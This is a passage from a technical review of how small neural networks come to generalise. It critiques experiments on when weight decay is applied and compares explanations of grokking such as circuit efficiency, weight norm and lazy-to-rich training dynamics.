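Adding intermediate steps to the training data for the digit task made the network learn faster and, in one version, changed the order in which it learned the digits. When the network had to write out the sum of each column before the answer, it needed about 1,000 training steps instead of 60,000. It still learned the thousands digit first, but learned the other three almost together. When it only had to group the digits by column, without adding them up, it needed 10,000 training steps and kept the original order.

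Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked when pretrained language models learned simple skills and combinations of them, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, the combination appeared no earlier than either part. It appeared before one part in 19 cases and before both in three. These exceptions don't prove that the model combined skills it lacked, because a model that has a skill may still fail a separate test of it because of how the test presents it.

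The two 2026 papers leave open whether the network can still learn a reusable addition module when no example trains addition alone. Exoo and colleagues varied the share of two-variable sums, but didn't report a run without any direct sums, which would test this.

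## Does it matter when in training weight decay is applied?

Most experiments keep the weight decay coefficient constant throughout training. Ali switched decay on for part of training and off for the rest, and concluded that a network settles into memorising or composing during a "critical window", and that decay has essentially no effect outside it. The experiments show that timing can matter a great deal, but they fit the critical-window account poorly.

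Ali trained a two-layer transformer of width 64 on the task with random permutations of 16 keys, where training leaves out 19 of the 64 ordered anchor pairs. Training ran for 20,000 steps with AdamW, from an initialisation multiplier of g = 0.8. Each step used 128 of the 720 training examples, so the network went through the data about 3,600 times.

| Steps with decay | Coefficient | Accuracy on withheld pairs |
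|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 0.004 | 15% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 0.004 | 93% |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 0.004 | 74% |
| 0 to 20,000 | 0.001 | 91% |

Each figure is an average over three seeds. Windows that opened between steps 2,500 and 12,500 gave 85% to 93% accuracy. Ali calls 15% chance level, although guessing at random among 16 keys would give about 6%.

The coefficient multiplied by the number of steps is 20 in every schedule with decay. Ali also tried shorter, stronger windows with the same product:

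| Position of window | 2,000 steps at 0.01 | 5,000 steps at 0.004 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 15% |
| Middle | 85% | 91% |
| Late | 50% | 74% |

Within each column, only the position differs, so the total amount of decay doesn't determine the solution.

### Late decay still works

Weight decay applied in the last quarter of training raised accuracy to 74% in networks that had already trained for 15,000 steps without it. It should have had no effect if the choice were final once the window had closed. Ali's introduction lists this schedule among those that leave accuracy at 15%, which contradicts the paper's own results.

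Late decay may perform worse than decay in the middle only because training stops when the decay window ends. A network with decay from step 5,000 to step 10,000 has another 10,000 steps to improve after decay ends. Continuing the late runs would show whether they catch up.

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, found the opposite pattern in networks that classify small photographs. Decay mattered early in training, and removing it after about 100 of 200 epochs did no harm. Starting it 50 epochs late raised the test error from 5% to 7%, about as bad as never using it. Their test images resembled the training images, whereas Ali tested new combinations, so the two results concern different kinds of generalisation. The photograph result still shows that early decay is not always useless.

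### The first 400 steps

Ali then kept the window 5,000 steps long and moved its start in increments of 100 steps, with four seeds per setting. Accuracy was 15% when the window started at step 0, 61% at step 100 and 93% at step 400. The results for step 100 varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points.

The windows starting at steps 0 and 400 share 4,600 steps. The later one works and lies almost entirely in the first quarter of training, so Ali's claim that decay in that quarter "does literally nothing" can't be right. The difference in outcome must come from either steps 0 to 400, when only the failing networks had decay, or steps 5,000 to 5,400, when only the successful ones did. Steps 5,000 to 5,400 are an unlikely cause, because windows that open after step 5,400 also work. Decay from the first step probably does lasting damage. A window from step 400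 to step 5,000 would test this directly.

Ali's explanation is that early decay shrinks the memorising and compositional solutions equally and so has no lasting effect. But if decay in the first 400 steps had no lasting effect, the two windows should give similar results.

The strength of the decay is a better explanation. In Ali's runs with constant decay, accuracy on withheld pairs fell from 93% to 28% when the coefficient rose from 0.001 to 0.003. The windows use 0.004 or 0.01, which is strong enough to ruin a network when applied throughout training. An early window may therefore fail because the decay is too strong for a network that has learned almost nothing. Constant decay at 0.001 also covers the first 5,000 steps, and it works. Ali doesn't report an early window at 0.001, which is needed to separate the effect of timing from that of strength.

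Too much weight decay can prevent learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 parameters to add numbers modulo 10, with ten seeds per setting. At a decay coefficient of 0.1, 90% of the runs generalised. At 1.0, none did, and the mean best accuracy on held-out sums was 2%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

The change between steps 0 and 400 is also less abrupt than it looks. Each step is a batch, so by step 500 the network has seen 64,000 examples and gone through the data about 89 times. Ali incorrectly describes 500 steps as fewer than 40 batches. At Ali's learning rate of 0.003, AdamW can move a weight by roughly 0.3 in 100 steps, which is three times the standard deviation of the initial weights. A network can therefore change a lot before a window opens at step 100.

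*Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) suggests that sensitivity to decay changes more gradually. It applied short pulses of decay at many points during the long plateau before generalisation. At some stage before generalisation, a pulse's effect on when the model generalised began to depend in an orderly way on the pulse's strength. The paper also cites earlier work in which tiny changes to the weights mattered far more early in training than later. This could help explain the spread between Ali's seeds at step 100.

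### How strong was the decay?

The algorithm printed in Ali's paper follows the usual AdamW rule, in which each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ (one minus the learning rate times the decay coefficient). For a window of 5,000 steps, this leaves

(1 − 0.003 × 0.004)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.94

of a weight that the loss doesn't push back. The decay removes only about 6%, and every other AdamW schedule in the equal-budget comparison removes the same amount.

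That is very little. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) shows that the weights in AdamW are a moving average of past updates, and *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives the average's length as roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. With Ali's printed values, this is about 83,000 steps, more than four times the length of the run. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) derives a delay before generalisation that is inversely proportional to ηλ, and observes this scaling in modular addition.

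Several of Ali's results are hard to explain with such weak decay. After 3,000 steps, a coefficient of 0.01 had roughly halved the participation ratio, the measure of how many directions a matrix uses. The printed rule would have removed only about 9% of each weight by then. Moreover, shrinking all the weights by the same fraction doesn't change the ratio. Raising the constant coefficient from 0.001 to 0.003 also destroyed generalisation, although under the printed rule this would increase the total shrinkage over 15,000 steps only from about 4% to 13%.

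The code may not have multiplied the weight decay coefficient by the learning rate. A coefficient of 0.004 would then remove 0.4% of a weight at every step and about 80% of its initial value in 400 steps. Under the usual AdamW convention, which includes the learning rate, the same decay would require a coefficient of about 1.3, and the constant schedule would require about 0.33. *Straight to Zero* gives 0.1 as the typical value for large language models. Alternatively, the code may have added the penalty to the gradient before AdamW rescaled it, which would make decay strong whenever the gradient of the loss was small. Confirming either explanation would require checking the code.

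The comparisons between Ali's AdamW schedules remain fair in any of these cases, because all the schedules would have the same error. But the coefficients can't be compared with those in other papers. If the learning rate was missing, it is also more plausible that early decay failed because it erased the initial weights before the network had learned anything to replace them.

### A different optimiser and a deeper network

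The firmest evidence that timing matters comes from Ali's repeat of the experiment using plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, at a learning rate of 0.1. In this setup, even the decay rule as printed removes about 86% of a weight that receives no gradient updates, so the decay is substantial whichever rule was used. Networks with decay in steps 5,000 to 10,000 scored 99% on withheld pairs, with little variation between seeds, compared with 32% for early decay and 52% for constant decay.

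Ali suggests that constant decay does badly under SGD because it keeps shrinking the compositional solution after the network has found it. Constant decay may also do badly because it causes damage in the first few hundred steps. Starting it at step 400 would distinguish between these explanations.

The AdamW runs in this comparison also show that results from three seeds can be unreliable. Constant decay gave 77% here, with a standard deviation of 27 points, but 91% in the first experiment. Three seeds are enough to distinguish 15% from 93%, but not to rank schedules that score 75% and 90%.

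With four layers, the results were lower and more varied:

| Schedule | Accuracy on withheld pairs |
|---|---|
| No decay | 11% |
| Early window | 10% |
| Three middle windows | 46% to 54% |
| Late window | 43% |
| Constant decay | 15% |

Of the nine networks with a middle window, four reached at least 65%, three were between 40% and 60%, and two stayed below 20%. With standard deviations of more than 20 points, the late window is indistinguishable from the middle ones, so there is no sign here that decay stops helping if applied late. Both schedules that apply decay from step 0 failed, including the weaker constant one.

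### Modular addition and SCAN

Ali reports that the critical window did not transfer to two tasks. One was addition modulo 67, with 40% of the sums in the training data. With constant decay, a network took about 700 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the remaining sums. With decay only from 10% to 60% of the way through training, it took about 3,500. Both ended near 100%. Ali concludes that this task needs sustained decay and that the permutation task needs it only for a limited time.

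Much of the delay may have been time spent waiting for the window to open. If these runs lasted 15,000 to 20,000 steps, like Ali's runs on the permutation task, the window opened at step 1,500 to 2,000, after the constant-decay network had generalised. The other network would then have needed only another 1,500 to 2,100 steps. Ali didn't report an early window or a run without decay, so the experiment can't show how timing affects modular addition. It is also unclear whether the task needs decay at all. In the model analysed in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), delayed generalisation can occur without it.

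The other task was SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the split Ali used, "jump" occurs only on its own during training and in longer commands at test time. No network translated any test command entirely correctly under any schedule. Networks trained without decay got 49% of individual output tokens right, and those trained with it got 55% to 57%.

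No schedule led to composition, so the SCAN results can't show whether timing matters either. Ali draws the same conclusion, and claims a critical window only for tasks where the network can reach both a memorising and a compositional solution. Zhang and colleagues did improve generalisation on another SCAN split, which uses "turn left" in place of "jump", by combining small initial weights with strong constant decay.

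### A theory with two speeds

Ali explains the window with a simplified model in which memorising and composing are separate paths. For key k and anchors i and j, its output is

f(k, i, j) = M_ij e_k + (u_jᵀ W₂ u_i) W₁ e_k,

where e_k is the embedding of the key, and u_i and u_j are the embeddings of the anchors. The first term is the memorising path, which has a separate matrix M_ij for every ordered anchor pair. The second is the compositional path, and all pairs share its matrices W₁ and W₂.

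The embeddings are fixed, and training follows gradient flow from small weights. Near the start, the memorising path approaches its solution at a rate σ that depends only on the key embeddings. The compositional path is a product of two small matrices, so each receives a gradient proportional to the size of the other. With anchor embeddings of length one, its rate is

σ g²/d.

For g = 0.8 and d = 64, learning to compose is 100 times slower than memorising, and the gap is wider with smaller initial weights. Ali's critical window is the period when the network has memorised the training data but the shared compositional path has barely grown. During this window, weight decay shrinks the many separate matrices M_ij, the training error rises again, and the shared path grows to remove it.

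The compositional path can't represent the rule it is supposed to learn, so it can't apply that rule to withheld pairs. The expression in brackets is a single number, so changing the anchors can only stretch, shrink or reverse the vector W₁e_k. If the network picks the key whose embedding best matches the output, this path can give at most two answers for each key, one when the number is positive and one when it is negative. But eight random permutations send a key to many different places.

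Ali also makes different assumptions about similar situations in the argument about decay. For an early window, Ali assumes that the memorising path grows back as soon as decay stops, because it is much faster. For a middle window, Ali assumes that it doesn't grow back, although it is still faster and nothing suppresses it any longer.

The predicted times don't match the experiments well either:

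- The theorem that early decay has no effect applies only if the window ends before about step 200 to 500. Ali's early window ends at step 5,000, so most of it falls inside the predicted critical window, where decay should work.
- Ali estimates that the critical window closes at step 12,000 to 15,000, after which decay should have no effect. Decay from step 15,000 gave 74%.
- With Ali's own constants, the formula puts the closing time after step 23,000, beyond the end of training. It then fails to explain why late decay does worse.
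- For g = 0.5, Ali calculates that the compositional path needs about 640 steps to get halfway, but this leaves out the division by the learning rate. The corrected figure is about 214,000 steps, while most networks at g = 0.5 succeeded within 20,000.

AdamW can move weights much faster than gradient flow, so the theory's time converts only approximately into training steps. The agreement Ali reports between the predicted and observed times is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

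### Why two theories of small weights disagree

Smaller initial weights favour memorising in Ali's theory but composing in the embedding theory of Yao and colleagues. The two theories conflict mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what the network has to learn.

Ali's model has fixed, distinct embeddings and a separate matrix for each anchor pair, so it can distinguish every pair from the start. Storing an answer is then an ordinary linear regression, whose speed doesn't depend on the initial size of the weights. To memorise, a transformer has to learn to distinguish the anchors and pass the information through several layers, and small weights slow that down too.

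In the simplified model of Yao and colleagues, both kinds of data pass through the same trainable embeddings and two weight matrices. Small initial weights slow learning on both, so the model learns faster on the data whose labels separate the embeddings sooner. If Ali's memorising path also passed through small trainable layers, its rate would depend on g as well, and the predicted gap could shrink or reverse.

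The tasks differ too. Yao and colleagues compare how fast one network learns two sets of data, while Ali compares two solutions for the same data. With random permutations, every anchor has the same label distribution, so the early signal described by the embedding theory is absent. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect small initial weights to help on Ali's task, and both sets of results could be right.

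### How small should the initial weights be?

Ali also challenges the advice to start with small weights. With a well-placed window and 12 seeds per setting, the results were:

| Multiplier g | Exponent γ | Seeds above 50% on withheld pairs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 8 of 12 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 0.59 | 12 of 12 | 85% |
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 12 of 12 | 97% |

At g = 0.5, some networks reached at least 99%, while the four that failed scored between 18% and 27%. Small initial weights therefore made the compositional solution less certain but didn't rule it out. If g = 0.5 and g = 1.1 had the same true success rate, all four failures would fall in the g = 0.5 group about 5% of the time. The means support the same trend, as do Ali's runs with constant decay, where g = 0.8 worked best.

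In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues found composition at γ = 0.8, which corresponds to g = 0.29 at Ali's width. Ali's 12-seed experiment is meant to correct that setting but doesn't test it, because it stops at γ = 0.67. The trend suggests that γ = 0.8 would do even worse on the permutation task, but that is an extrapolation.

The success at g = 1.1 doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues either. They found that stronger decay lets networks with larger initial weights compose, and Ali's decay may have been much stronger than its printed coefficient suggests. The remaining dispute is whether smaller initial weights do harm.

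The timing of weight decay may matter only when training is short. Ali trained networks for 20,000 updates, while Zhang and colleagues used about 92,000 in their phase experiments. Small weights take longer to grow, so Ali limits the claim to a fixed training time. Training the four failed networks for longer would show whether they were learning slowly or had stopped making progress.

Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), from the same group as Zhang, also moved away from very small weights when they trained larger models. In *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, they note that a small initialisation may slow training and report sudden jumps in the loss that became more common as models grew. For a language model with 2.4 billion parameters, they chose γ = 0.58, which performed slightly better than γ = 1.

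## Why can generalisation arrive long after the training data are fitted?

Small transformers sometimes answer every training example correctly, then train for hundreds of times longer without visible progress before they learn to answer new examples as well. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this delay in *Grokking* and called it "grokking".

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" trained two-layer transformers to fill in tables of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ is an operation such as addition or division modulo 97. Each network was trained on a random part of the table and tested on the rest.

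In the best-known run, the network trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions. Training accuracy came close to 100% in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly moved for the first 100,000 steps and approached 100% only after nearly a million. At the paper's usual batch size of 512, the network would have needed about 100 passes through the training data to fit them and about 100,000 to generalise. Several later explanations of grokking depend on weight decay, which this run did not use.

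The delay was longest when the network had barely enough data to generalise. Another table gave the result of combining any two permutations of five objects. When the network trained on 25% to 30% of this table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50% but hardly changed the time needed to fit the training data. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make generalisation take five to eight times as long. Weight decay helped more than any other adjustment Power and colleagues tried. With it, the network needed less than half as much data to generalise as it did with most of the others.

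### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. The network was a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network treats each number as a rotation. At frequency k, the number a becomes a turn through the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number then means k whole turns, which change nothing, so the rotations wrap round just as the sums do. The calculation has three steps:

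1. The embeddings supply the sine and cosine of w_k a and w_k b for a few frequencies.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these into the sine and cosine of the summed angle, w_k(a + b). Its cosine, for example, is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer c a score made up of the terms cos(w_k(a + b − c)). Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

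This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take the sum 100 + 20 = 120, which leaves remainder 7. If all five waves have equal weight, three of the candidates score as follows:

| Frequency | Answer 7 | Answer 8 | Answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
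| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

The numbers 7 and 15 are almost indistinguishable at frequency 14 alone, because the eight steps between them make almost exactly one full turn. The other frequencies separate them.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies increased the loss considerably. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

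### Gradual change beneath the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training, using two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the five key frequencies in the output, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. The excluded loss removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training data, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

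| Epochs | Visible behaviour | Change inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises without using the key frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both losses stay flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | The weights shrink quickly and the stored answers disappear |

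So the network built most of the rotation algorithm while its test results did not improve. Until weight decay removed the stored answers, they presumably outweighed the correct ones on new pairs.

Researchers can't use these measures to forecast when a network will generalise, because they can identify the key frequencies only from the fully trained network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes this as typical, since researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

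### A cheap circuit and a costly one

The rotation algorithm explains what the network learns, but not why it would abandon a solution that already fits the data. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, answer with a competition between two circuits. One stores the training answers and the other computes them by a general rule. Grokking needs three conditions:

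- both circuits fit the training data, but only the general one works on new data;
- the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally large scores with smaller weights;
- the general circuit takes longer to learn.

Even at 100% training accuracy, the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the scores of the correct answers grow. Larger scores normally require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. But the network can raise the scores without increasing its total weight by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, which needs less weight to produce the same scores.

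In a simulation of two such circuits, Varma and colleagues removed the conditions one at a time. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss fell with the training loss. When the general circuit was less efficient, it never grew and the test loss stayed high.

### The critical amount of data

The general circuit is not always cheaper. A rule costs the same however many examples it covers, while a stored table has to grow with every new example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general circuit needs squared weights totalling 600 to reach a given score, and that each stored example adds 0.4:

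| Training examples | Cost of the stored table | Cost of the general circuit | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 600 | Stored table |
| 1,500 | 600 | 600 | Neither |
| 3,800 | 1,520 | 600 | General circuit |

The crossing point, here 1,500 examples, is the critical data size. Below it, weight decay favours memorising. Doubling the decay coefficient doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the crossing point does not move. The strength of decay should therefore affect how fast the network changes but not which solution it reaches.

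Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. They trained some networks on random labels to isolate memorising. To isolate the general rule, they trained others on large training sets and kept those whose output came almost entirely from the rotation algorithm. The memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew, but the generalising networks did not. The results varied considerably between random seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.

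A more surprising prediction was that a network could lose its ability to generalise. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table until every answer was correct, then continued training on a small subset. Accuracy on the removed pairs collapsed when the subset was below a certain size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay tested. The subset contained nothing that contradicted the rule, so ordinary overwriting by new material can't explain the loss.

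Near the critical size, the two circuits should be evenly matched, and a network might end with a mixture of both. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six settled at an intermediate test accuracy long after fitting the data. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it, so these runs support the theory less strongly than the collapse does.

The account relies on the general circuit being slow to learn but does not explain why it is. Part of the reason may be that numbers in modular addition have nearly identical label distributions, so little separates their embeddings early in training. The account also does not fully explain the million-step run by Power and colleagues, which had no weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker preference for efficient circuits.

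### Weights that start too large

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had proposed a simpler cause, the overall size of the weights. For each size, they plotted the lowest training loss a network can reach and the corresponding test loss. The training loss is low at every size above some threshold, but the test loss is low only in a narrow zone around a particular size, w_c. A network that starts with weights larger than w_c quickly fits the training data with a nearby solution, but its weights then have to shrink before it generalises.

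If weight decay alone does the shrinking, at rate λ, the size after time t is w₀e^(−λt), and the network reaches the zone after

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / λ.

Halving the weight decay should therefore double the delay before generalisation. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in a small network that learned to imitate another one. The time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to weight decay, while the time it took to fit the training data didn't depend on weight decay.

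Large initial weights and a small dataset can also produce the delay in tasks where it does not normally appear. A network trained on only 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted its data within 100 steps and began to generalise at around 1,000 steps. The same approach produced a delay on handwritten digits. Holding the weights at a small fixed size almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task.

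Arithmetic tasks show the delay even when the weights start at standard sizes, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the embeddings. The later layers have to classify about p² separate pairs of numbers when the embeddings are random, but only about p sums when they are ordered. The weight size that suits a network with random embeddings is therefore too large once the embeddings become ordered.

### Features that change late

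Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, produced grokking that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights can explain. They trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent with no weight decay. The network generalised late, and its weights grew throughout training.

Their explanation concerns features, the quantities that the inner layers compute from the input. For small changes in the weights w, a network's output is approximately

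f(w) ≈ f(w₀) + ∇f(w₀) · (w − w₀).

In the lazy regime, training only reweights the features that the network had at the start, whereas in the rich regime it changes the features themselves. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the data with its initial random features and only later learns better ones.

They tested this without changing the initial weights by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is 100, the output before scaling has to move by only 0.01 to move the final output by 1, so the network can fit its data while its features barely change. They adjusted the learning rate so that the outputs started moving at the same speed for every α. A large α lengthened the delay and a small one removed it. These effects appeared both on handwritten digits and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied.

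The theory also accounts for the effect of large initial weights, which make training lazy too. It also explains why the delay requires an intermediate amount of data. In one of the paper's examples, learning a quadratic function of D variables takes roughly D² examples with fixed features, but roughly D with changing features. For 100 variables, a delay is therefore possible between about 100 and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. With fewer examples the network can't learn the function, and with more it generalises at once.

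### How far the explanations agree

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit efficiency | The preferred solution switches at a data size that doesn't depend on the strength of decay | Some networks grok without weight decay |
| Weight size | The delay is inversely proportional to weight decay | Some networks grok while their weights grow |
| Changing features | Output scale changes the delay even when the initial weights are the same | It doesn't predict the exact delay or the amount of data needed |

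These explanations address different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Circuit efficiency concerns which solution the network ends up with, and the theory of changing features concerns how long it takes to leave its first one. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses two such stages together. The network quickly approaches the solution that nearly fixed features allow, then slowly drifts to one with learned features. Weight decay can start or speed up the second stage but is not necessary for it.

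The weakest claim is that large weights directly cause the delay. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) accepts that weight size and grokking often go together but calls the causal link unclear. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) defends a causal role, but cites reports of grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, even as the weights grew. Weight decay still strongly affects whether and when networks generalise in many set-ups. None of the networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and in Ali's experiments the timing of the decay also mattered.

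### Learning the rule and the exceptions

All three explanations describe a network moving from one solution to another, but a network can also contain both at once. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. A network could fit these roughly 1,650 random labels only by memorising them.

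Without any regularisation, a network with 500 hidden neurons learned the random labels but still answered nearly all the test sums correctly.

Doshi and colleagues could tell which neurons did which job, because the neurons that carry the rule have wave-shaped weights. They broke each neuron's weights into frequencies x₁, x₂, … and computed

Σ|xᵢ|⁴ / (Σ|xᵢ|²)².

This ratio is high for a neuron tuned to a single frequency and falls to 1/97 when the weights are spread evenly over all of them. The neurons formed two groups. Deleting neurons one by one from the low end reduced accuracy on the random labels, while accuracy on the correct labels and the test set stayed high. When neurons were deleted from the high end instead, the network still fitted the random labels but no longer followed the rule.

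Weight decay changed the balance:

| Weight decay | Random labels | Test sums |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stored | Correct |
| 5 | Partly stored | Correct |
| 15 | Not stored | Correct |
| 20 | Not stored | Correct at first, then lost |

At a coefficient of 15, the network gave the correct answers to the mislabelled sums, so its training accuracy settled near 65% while its test accuracy reached 100%. It had first fitted all the training data, then lost the labels it had memorised. At a coefficient of 20, the weights eventually shrank towards zero and the network lost the rule as well.

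Here the strength of weight decay affects the final solution, whereas it made no difference in the experiments on critical data size. This is expected because both circuits fit the training data when the labels are clean, so the outcome depends only on which circuit needs smaller weights. With random labels, dropping the stored answers shrinks the weights but increases the error, so it lowers the total loss only if decay is strong enough.

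Most of these experiments used networks without attention. In one-layer transformers, stronger decay also favoured the rule over the random labels.

### How the delay depends on data

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how long networks take to generalise across 384 combinations of settings. The networks had two hidden layers and no attention, and they learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97. The time to reach 95% test accuracy followed the approximate law

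T ∝ D^(−2.04) λ^(−0.64) η^(−0.50) H^(−0.27),

where D is the fraction of the table used for training, λ is weight decay, η is the learning rate and H is the width. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times faster. The law accounts for 73% of the variation in log T.

Kataria's fit probably doesn't hold close to the minimum amount of data. According to the fit, going from 30% to 25% of the table should lengthen training by a factor of only 1.45, whereas the permutation results of Power and colleagues imply a five- to eightfold increase. The tasks and networks differ, but Kataria's smallest fraction was 30%, so the fit had no data from the region where training time rises most steeply.

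The exponent for weight decay is also smaller than the value of 1 that Liu and colleagues derived. This may be because the fit leaves out 59 runs that had not generalised within 150,000 steps. These runs were most common with weak decay, so leaving them out makes weak decay seem to delay generalisation less than it does. A second model that included these runs gave effects in the same direction.

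Kataria conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1.0, memorising is stable and generalisation is suppressed however long training lasts. Runs limited to 150,000 steps can't establish that, and many runs with a weight decay of 0.1 did generalise.

### No handover between modules

Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, tested the natural guess that memorising and generalising happen in different parts of a transformer, with the feed-forward layers storing answers until attention takes over. The experiment used two-layer transformers that added modulo 47. All 12 networks grokked, with a median delay of 3,725 steps. For comparison, Yang trained 12 copies from the same starting weights on about a third of the data, and none generalised.

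To measure what each part contributed, Yang replaced the outputs of the embeddings, the attention layers and the feed-forward layers with their averages, in every possible combination, and divided the loss in accuracy of prediction among them. Two results contradict a handover:

- While the networks were still memorising, attention already contributed more to the training answers than the feed-forward layers did, by 0.33 bits per example. This held in all 12 networks.
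- Between memorising and generalising, every part became more useful on unseen sums. The gains over the comparison networks were 0.99 bits per example for embeddings, 1.01 for attention and 0.85 for feed-forward layers.

The final position also attended to the right inputs early, giving 98% of its attention to the two numbers before the networks generalised. The form of the information changed instead. Waves at a few frequencies accounted for 67% to 92% of the first attention layer's gain, depending on how Yang replaced the outputs. These waves affected the answer mainly through the last feed-forward layer.

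The result fits the gradual build-up that Nanda and colleagues saw. In these networks, the general solution reused the existing route with a better code, which suggests that the "circuits" in the competition theory need not be separate parts of the network. Replacing outputs with averages puts a network in states that never occur in normal use, but the main findings held when the replacements were real outputs from other examples.

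### Fitting without ever generalising

Sometimes generalisation never arrives. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, with actions that lead from one state to another. In one world, "right" always undoes "left". A network trained on the fact that going left from state 1 leads to state 2 could therefore infer that going right from state 2 leads back to state 1. The training data included 95% of the transitions, and the other 5% could be inferred from those and the rule.

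The networks trained on paths of two actions. In one version, the input included the state in the middle of the path. In the other, the input included only the starting state and the actions, and the network had to predict both later states.

When the middle state was hidden, a transformer had fitted all the training transitions by step 1,200 but needed 16,000 steps to reach 50% accuracy on the withheld ones, and eventually exceeded 93%. When the middle state was visible, the network fitted the same paths but stayed at chance on the withheld transitions throughout its 150,000 steps. Larger models and more computation did not help.

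A long wait after fitting the data therefore does not indicate that generalisation will follow. In this experiment, generalisation depended on whether the training task required the network to chain actions internally. Hiding the middle state was not enough for networks to learn every rule. They never learned that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start.

The networks also had trouble when one inference depended on another. After training on two-action paths, they got 95% of the withheld transitions right when these followed directly from observed ones, but only 49% when they first had to infer another missing transition. Training on four-action paths raised the 49% to 95%.

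### A race that generalisation can win first

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a competition that can run in the reverse order. In-context learning means adapting to the input without changing the weights. Their two-layer transformers predicted the next symbol in sequences from K random processes, each with its own fixed probabilities for which symbol follows which.

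A network can solve this task by recognising which of the K processes produced the sequence and recalling the probabilities it stored for that process. It can also estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for processes it has not seen before.

| Number of processes K | Course of training |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises the processes |
| About 94 to 7,000 | It learns the general method, then gradually switches to memorising |
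| Above about 7,000 | It keeps the general method |

Near the lower boundary, networks with different random seeds learned the general method either early or not at all during the experiment. Gibson and colleagues attribute this boundary to speed, because the circuit that develops faster comes to determine the predictions, which leaves the other with little training signal. Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing only the general circuit roughly doubled the number of processes at which it began to dominate. Giving the network the identity of the process, which speeds up memorising, raised that number tenfold.

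In the middle range, networks generalise first and later lose that ability. This is consistent with the efficiency theory, because the two solutions fit the training data unequally. A network that has memorised the training processes can recognise which one produced a sequence and predict well from a shorter stretch of it, so memorising gives a lower training loss. In modular addition with clean labels, both solutions give the right answer on every training example, so the rule's greater efficiency can determine which one the network ends up using. The upper boundary of the range is extrapolated from how long the networks kept the general method, and Gibson and colleagues think it marks the limit of what the memorising circuit can store.

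### Composition and delay

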